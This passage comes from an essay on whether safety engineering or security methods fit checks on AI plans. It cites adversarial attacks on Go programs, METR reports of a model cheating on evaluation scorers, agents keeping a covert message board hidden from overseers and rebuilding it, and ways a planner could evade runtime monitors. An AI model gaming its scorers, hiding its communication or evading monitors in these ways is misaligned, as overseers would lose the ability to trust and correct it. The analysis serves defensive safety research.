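| Trained on 10 million random games | 67% | 97% |
| Trained on 16 million human games | 11% | About 39% |
| The same model, after 60 random opening moves | 50% | 86% |

The model trained on human games looked fairly safe against random moves, but the error-seeking opponent made it fail more than three times as often. Unfamiliar openings made the model worse against both. Yet an opponent that always chose the move to which the model gave the lowest probability made it fail only about as often as one that moved at random. Putting a model in unusual situations is therefore a poor substitute for searching for its errors directly.

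Balogh and Jelasity conclude that none of the 24 models is sound, meaning that each sometimes produces an illegal move. Their experiment didn't count missing legal replies, which are the dangerous error in Skalse's chess example. The comparison between opponents is still useful because it holds the model fixed and changes only how the opponent selects moves.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

The gap can be much larger when an opponent has time to train. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. KataGo beats the best human players, but the researchers found weaknesses that, as far as they knew, no one else had found since people began using it in 2019. Ordinary opponents try to play well, and their moves are largely unrelated to KataGo's particular errors, so they are close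 to blind selection.

The trained opponent could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, and its training rewarded any strategy that won. This makes it closest to strategic selection, though people gave it the goal of beating KataGo. Its best-known tactic is to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo usually gives itself a more than 99% chance of winning until shortly before the capture, often until the move just before it.

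An opponent trained to beat the Go program KataGo won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which is enough for superhuman play. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million steps, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The opponent's training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's, and the opponent loses to human amateurs. A planner might therefore find errors in a checking model that is far more capable overall than the planner.

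Other programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the opponent won 6% of its games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy by studying its games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. So keeping a checking model secret may give little protection if the planner can be trained against a similar one.

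#### How the defences fared

Wang and colleagues had first trained an opponent that used a simpler trick, getting KataGo to pass too early. They blocked the trick with a fixed rule, and that opponent then lost all 1,000 games. Repeating the training against the repaired program produced the opponent that captures rings. This took about 100 times as much computing, partly because the new opponent also had to win when KataGo searched ahead.

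KataGo's developers then added examples of the ring trick to its training. The original opponent almost entirely stopped winning, and won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that searched only 32 steps. After more training against the new networks, the opponent used a slight variation on the same trick to win 47% of 400 games in which KataGo searched 4,096 steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained opponents:

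| Defence | KataGo-style program's search steps per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the trick, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same defence, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same defence, against another opponent | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

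The 91% came from a new trick that doesn't involve rings. In the third row, the opponent had less than 5% of the defender's training budget and no access to the earlier rounds. The defence still helped, since that opponent won only 4% of games when the defended program searched 4,096 steps.

The program that went through nine rounds could usually beat every opponent it had already faced, if it searched at least 16 steps. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes few resources, but that the defences don't generalise well to new attacks. To a human player, the variations on the ring trick look much alike and are easy to avoid. If engineers repair each loophole they find in a gate, it might likewise stop every plan they have already seen but still pass new versions of those plans.

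There are two reasons not to apply these win rates to a gate that checks plans. First, KataGo's errors are in its learned judgement of who is winning. Its search uses the real rules of Go, and a proof from those rules that a sequence of moves wins would hold against any opponent. Second, the researchers built the opponents to find errors, so the results show how well looking for errors can work, but not how often a planner would do so unprompted.

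### Language models and test scorers

Language models provide some evidence about unprompted seeking. In a June post, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids.

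METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same tools. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

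METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The figures also don't give the share of attempts that involved cheating, since a few long tasks can change the estimate a lot. But counting every pass as a success would give the model a time horizon more than 20 times as long as METR's standard method does, so taking a scorer's verdicts at face value can be very misleading.

At least some of this selection was probably strategic, because METR observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. But taking a forbidden shortcut may be merely goal-driven, since a model can do so without knowing of any flaw in the scorer. METR also believes that how often a model cheats depends partly on the wording of its prompts and instructions.

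METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days at OpenAI, found that the AI agents in one security incident seemed to act mainly in order to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked. This is strategic selection, and the closest of these cases to a planner that studies the world model checking its plans. It is evidence against the view that capable systems won't look for flaws in an evaluator, at least when the evaluator is separate from their own values. The behavior could be explained by training, if that training rewarded the systems for passing automatic tests.

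A test scorer differs from a safety specification, however. A scorer typically runs a limited number of checks on a finished answer, and a wrong answer can pass them. A verifier requires a valid proof, so copying an answer from a hidden file wouldn't help. Test results also don't measure how hard it would be to exploit a false premise behind the proof. Cheating on a test may harm nobody, so a model that does it might still refuse to submit a plan that it knew would hurt people.

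METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, which was fairly overt. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that models had stopped looking for flaws, or that they had become better at hiding their cheating.

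## Safety engineering and security as ways to treat model errors

KataGo almost never loses to opponents who just try to play well, but it loses most of its games to an opponent trained to find its errors. Whether it is reliable depends on which opponent its users expect, and the same is true of a checking model. To deal with such errors, safety engineers estimate how often each part will fail, then add margins and independent layers until the risk of disaster is low enough. Security engineers instead ask whether an attacker could find any way through, even one that people would rarely come across by chance.

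### Two checks that each miss one harmful plan in a thousand

Suppose every plan must pass two checks, and each check wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both pass one harmful plan in a million. A planner that selects plans without regard to the checks' errors and proposes one harmful plan a day would get one through about every 2,700 years.

A planner that searches needs only one plan that both checks miss. Whether such a plan exists depends on how many harmful plans the planner could write:

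| Harmful plans the planner could write | Expected number that both checks miss | Chance that at least one exists |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Almost certain |

The blind planner's risk per harmful proposal is the same in every row. There can also be far more possible plans than this. If a plan has 1,000 steps with ten options for each, there are 10^1000 possible plans. Even if only one in a billion were harmful, people would need more than 330 independent checks of this quality to expect no harmful plan to pass them all.

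A planner that can only submit harmful plans at random will need about a million attempts to find one that passes both checks. But if it learns which check rejected each plan, and can change the part that one check examines without changing the other check's result, it can get past the checks one at a time, in about 1,000 attempts each. Reporting only whether a plan passed both checks would prevent this. A planner that already knows both checks' errors can pass on its first attempt.

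Independent checks are also hard to arrange. Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several layers of protection. If a tenth of the first check's misses come from a cause that the second check shares, such as the same faulty map of a factory's drains, the joint miss rate rises from one in a million to about one in 10,000. A planner that searches for plans that pass both checks could exploit the errors in that map. But two mediocre checks that never miss the same plan would stop every harmful plan, whoever proposed it. Against a planner that searches, it therefore matters more that the checks fail on different plans than that each one rarely fails.

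### Programming against a malicious opponent

Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995) distinguishes accidental failures from deliberate ones. Engineers usually deal with the accidental kind, which the paper calls programming Murphy's computer. When an opponent controls the network, the task is more like programming Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

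Their subject was cryptographic protocols, in which computers exchange a few messages to prove their identities. Many of these protocols have only two to five messages, yet a flaw in one went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in another, which Needham had helped to design, for seventeen. The attack on Needham's protocol resembles a trick for beating a grandmaster at postal chess, in which you play two grandmasters at once, one as white and one as black, and pass each one's moves to the other. An attacker could relay messages between two computers so that one accepted the attacker as the other. Adding names to the messages fixed the flaw.

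Attackers rarely broke the encryption itself. One British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card but didn't link it to the account number. A criminal changed the account number on his own card to someone else's and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN. A planner trying to defeat a gate would presumably also target the proof's assumptions rather than the proof itself.

Bruce Schneier, who wrote a leading cryptography textbook, described the attitude this work requires. In a passage quoted in Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, he wrote that engineers normally think about how to make things work, while security requires thinking about "how things can be made to fail". When a friend was surprised that a toy company would post live ants to a customer, Schneier was more interested that it would post them to anyone the customer named.

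Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, applied these ideas to AI in two fictional dialogues. The first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), describes a program that takes one kilobyte of input. Of about 10^2400 possible inputs, 10^100 make the program misbehave. A billion random inputs a second wouldn't hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understood the program might find one. The dialogue's security expert adds that "what matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". On this view, goal-driven selection calls for some security methods even if nobody intends harm.

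The dialogue distinguishes blocking attacks that a designer has imagined from removing the assumptions that attacks exploit. A programmer worried about stolen passwords might encrypt the password file and hide the key. Hiding seven keys in seven places would add little, because an attacker who could read the disk directly could probably read them all. A better design stores only a one-way hash, a scrambled version of the password that can't practically be reversed if the password is strong. An attacker who reads the file then still doesn't have what the system accepts as a password. Omohundro's list of permitted DNA sequences also removes an assumption, because the gate no longer depends on predicting what an unlisted sequence would do.

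Yudkowsky also argues that developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, while relying on other defences to make it fail. When a planner with a different goal looks for plans that pass a gate, it seems to be running such a search. By this standard, the first line of defence should be a planner that doesn't search for harmful plans, with the gate as a useful second.

Security takes extra work, and not every product needs it. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) accepts that fixing bugs as they appear is often the right choice for software that handles no money or valuable data, has no internet connection and can't injure anyone. For a novel system that does need security, it gives a very optimistic minimum of two extra years or 50% more development time, whichever is less. It adds that OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security,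 can't do a tenth of what the more popular Ubuntu does, because OpenBSD's developers couldn't review that much code carefully enough.

In practice, security engineers also consider how difficult an attack would be. In an online debate about the dialogues, one participant said that hardly anyone worries about Rowhammer because it is so hard to carry out reliably and without being noticed. That judgement is about human attackers, though, and would no longer hold for a planner that could design such attacks easily.

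### Whether the analogy misleads

In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that computer security is a poor guide to training AI because in training "there's no creative intelligence that's plotting your demise". A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. But a training technique that gives an AI good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because the training process doesn't adapt to defeat it.

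Pope also denies that good values have to withstand every possible input. Extreme pain or exhaustion could make any person behave badly, but most people avoid being tortured into acting against their morals. He cares about whether an AI steers towards or away from situations that would corrupt its values. ChatGPT's users try to make it break its rules, but Pope saw no sign that ChatGPT itself steered ordinary conversations towards breaking them.

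One critic replied that the difference between software engineering and security is whether the system "is thinking back", and that an intelligent AI will do so. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but said that the laws governing training are not adversarial. The critic accepted this, but described training as a search for any program that scores well. In the critic's view, most training objectives would produce a misaligned program, so developers need a security mindset when they choose one. They therefore disagreed mostly about how easily training produces a bad planner, and much less about how to treat one.

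Another objection, that trained AI systems tolerate small errors that would break ordinary programs, may apply to the planner, but it doesn't apply to the verifier, which is an ordinary program with a fixed pass mark. If the checking model evaluates a plan incorrectly, the verifier can't detect that the plan looks odd.

Pope's argument is about giving an AI good values, and people build a gate partly in case that fails. Suppose training has a 1% chance of producing a planner with harmful goals, and the gate stops 99% of harmful plans in tests. If the harmful planner can find the plans that pass, the risk is close to 1%, rather than the one in 10,000 suggested by multiplying the two figures. The gate then adds almost no protection in the case where people most need it, though it would still stop most of the accidentally harmful plans from a planner with good values.

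A 2026 post on the blog of Foretellix, which makes software for testing autonomous vehicles, gives a similar answer from a verification engineer's perspective. The post says that whether checking an AI's alignment is more like safety or security depends on the AI. Defending against an advanced model that is already unaligned resembles security and is extremely hard, while improving a mostly aligned model, and stopping at the first sign of misalignment, resembles safety work.

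For safety work, the post recommends mapping the situations that tests have covered. For an autonomous vehicle, the map might combine types of manoeuvre, traffic and weather. When a test fails, developers go back to the last version they trust, try a better solution and test it thoroughly. They also use the failure to extend the map, so that they look for related problems and don't just fix one. Untested situations stay on record as a remaining risk.

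Applying this to a checking model would help engineers find whole classes of error, but it could miss a rare error inside a category they had tested. If a chess model wrongly forbids *en passant* in one position in 10,000, a hundred tests of pawn captures will probably all pass.

The post also describes an incident that looks more like a security problem. OpenAI's agents had been running a covert message board inside an internal software repository since early May 2026. OpenAI wiped the board in July without knowing it existed, and within days the agents had rebuilt it through a different mechanism, which a random fault would not do.

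### Both languages in Guaranteed Safe AI

Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI draw on both disciplines. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the approach "safety engineering applied to ASL-4 AI", where ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's classification of how dangerous a model could be. She also describes it as high-security containment from which people can still get useful information, and compares it with research on using powerful AI systems without trusting them.

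A safety engineer can accept a small chance of error at each step, as in the formula (1 − ε)^n, if the planner doesn't seek out the errors, but containment has to work against an AI that is trying to get out. Ammann limits this requirement to AI systems that might manipulate people, copy themselves to other computers or do research on their own, but can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. In security, a statement like this of what the attacker can do is called a threat model. People would need evidence that a planner was still within those limits, and would have to reconsider the guarantee if the planner exceeded them.

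Omohundro took a more explicit security view in a comment on Ammann's post. He expected increasingly powerful AI systems to find and exploit every vulnerability, and wrote that "we need a model of the adversary". If the adversary can attack only through the digital channels the designers provided, proofs about the software are enough. If it can attack physically, designers also need models of the device and proofs that cover a whole class of attackers, which goes beyond common practice.

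In the same discussion, a researcher who works on Guaranteed Safe AI compared the approach to layers of Swiss cheese, and thought this made "guaranteed" the wrong word. In this common safety engineering image, each layer of defence has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Others replied that Guaranteed Safe AI could be one layer in a wider defence without being full of holes itself. The image suits accidents better than attacks, because a planner that knows where the holes are can choose a plan that passes through a hole in every layer.

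### Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

A runtime monitor, like the one Skalse proposed for chess, stops the plan or hands control to a simpler backup when events differ too much from the checking model's predictions. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation that approximated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. Nobody had proved a limit on the resulting error, but a monitor could detect when the ball behaved differently from the simulation and switch to a backup.

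Monitors work well against errors that grow gradually. Suppose the checking model predicts that a tank will warm by 1 degree a minute, but the tank warms by 1.5. If a monitor sounds an alarm when the difference reaches 5 degrees, the alarm will sound after ten minutes. If the tank takes an hour to become dangerous and backup cooling needs 20 minutes to work, the cooling will work in time.

Another plan might warm the tank exactly as predicted for 55 minutes and then start a reaction that bursts it within two minutes. Even if the monitor worked perfectly, the backup would be 18 minutes too late. The monitor and backup can protect people only if the time between the first detectable deviation and the point of no return is longer than the time needed to detect the problem and respond.

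A safety engineer can estimate that delay from typical faults. If the planner searches, the delay has to be long enough for every plan that passes the gate. Engineers who distrust the checking model can't use it to establish this, but they may be able to rely on a simpler fact. For example, if the building contains no chemicals that react quickly, the tank can't burst within two minutes.

The black-box simplex architecture also needs a model to predict whether the backup could still recover. Suppose that model omits that a relief valve jams at high pressure. The model will pass a plan that reaches that pressure, and will also predict that the backup can recover by opening the valve. Engineers can make this common-cause failure less likely with a backup that doesn't rely on the model's predictions, such as a metal disc made to burst at a fixed pressure. They could also test the backup on real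 equipment, starting from many states.

A planner that knows the alarm threshold could stay just below it, for instance by keeping the tank 4.9 degrees above the prediction all year. A lower threshold would catch this but cause more false alarms. If the monitor makes a comparison every minute and has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each time, it will stop the factory about once a week, and staff will want to raise the threshold. A planner that would benefit from a higher threshold could encourage this by proposing plans that set off harmless alarms.

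People can also monitor the assumptions behind a prediction, and such a monitor can act before any prediction has failed. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers have validated for certain conditions. A predictive model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but the car also has to detect when visibility falls below the level its safety case assumes and work out what it can still do safely.

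Zou, who works on AI safety assurance at the University of York, argues that a model can predict well without providing assurance, which is justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in its intended setting. Current world models often leave out safety constraints, limits on uncertainty and the conditions under which safety claims hold. Engineers then record these elsewhere, and may define acceptable risk differently in the simulator, the monitor and the safety case. If a checking model assumes that staff will stop a pump when a warning light comes on, while the monitor's designers assume that the pump stops by itself, a plan can pass both checks and still cause a flood.

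### Where verified software has failed

Formally verified software has had this kind of mismatch. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. The researchers read and tested the code and found 16 bugs. Many were serious, including bugs that crashed servers, returned incorrect results or invalidated the proofs' guarantees.

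Fonseca and colleagues traced the bugs to violated assumptions that the verified parts relied on. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, explains that verified code still uses an ordinary operating system to send messages, and that the software that checks the proofs may have bugs. The specification can also be too weak, for example if it doesn't define whether the system may carry out the same request twice.

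A gate would have similar boundaries. The verifier might read "pump at 10" as ten litres a minute, while the pump reads it as ten litres a second. If this mismatch affected every plan, the first trial would reveal it. If it affected only an instruction that engineers never use, ordinary tests would miss it, and a planner with information about the mismatch could use that instruction.

Wi-Fi provides a clearer case of an error that mattered mainly to someone looking for it. Under the WPA2 standard, a device and a router exchange four messages, known as a handshake, to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved that this handshake kept the key secret and confirmed the identity of both sides. In 2016, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of the University of Leuven found an attack on the handshake, and their group published it in October 2017.

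1. The router sends the third message, and the device starts to use the key.
2. The attacker makes the router's third message arrive again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time and resets a counter that should never repeat.
4. The device now encrypts new data in the same way as old data, so the attacker can compare the two and work out what they contain.

The attack didn't contradict the proof. The key stayed secret and both sides were who they claimed to be, but the proof didn't cover when or how often a device should install the key. Even without an attacker, messages get lost and routers sometimes resend the third one. This does little harm unless somebody is recording the traffic, so people would rarely have noticed it. Years of normal use were therefore poor evidence that the handshake was secure.

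Proofs can still be useful despite these cases. Attackers failed to defeat the verified helicopter software that Ammann cites, and Anderson and Needham found that formal methods had exposed many flaws in protocols. In their experience, most of the work was stating a protocol precisely, after which any bug was usually obvious. They concluded that designers should state their goals and starting assumptions explicitly, which is also one of the main arguments for Guaranteed Safe AI. But a planner can also use a written list of assumptions to find weaknesses, so engineers have to test the assumptions as well as write them down.

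### Facts about the planner that would decide the treatment

Several facts about a planner bear on whether people can rely on failure rates or have to look for every path through the gate:

| | Failure rates are reasonable if | Security methods are needed if |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The planner knows nothing relevant that the checking model lacks | It knows about errors that engineers haven't found |
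| Goal | Hidden harm doesn't help its goal | Hidden harm helps its goal |
| Training | Developers never rewarded it for passing checks | They rewarded passing, whatever the method |
| Attempts | It gets few attempts and little feedback | It can try many plans and learn why each one failed |
| Response to a moved error | Its loophole plans stay at the base rate | Its plans follow the error to its new place |

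A goal-driven planner does not always fit either the safety engineering or the security approach. Engineers can still use a failure rate for it, but they have to measure that rate on plans the planner chose, because plans from a reference distribution would make it look too safe. They also have to measure the rate again whenever the planner becomes more capable. This approach doesn't work for a strategic planner that can recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

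The size of the possible harm matters as well. One critic of Yudkowsky's dialogues pointed out that the payments company PayPal succeeded largely by fighting fraud, which its founders hadn't expected to be a problem. A laboratory that handles pathogens can't learn from early losses the way a company can.

People who are unsure whether a planner searches for loopholes can compare costs. Suppose a disaster would cost £10 billion. With ordinary safety engineering, the chance of one is a millionth if the planner is blind to loopholes and a tenth if it searches for them. Security methods would reduce the tenth to a thousandth, but would cost an extra £50 million, including the value of the good plans they reject. They are worth buying if people think the chance that the planner searches is more than about 5%. If the worst possible outcome would cost only £100 million, they wouldn't be worth buying,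 because even against a planner that was certain to search they would save less than £10 million on average.
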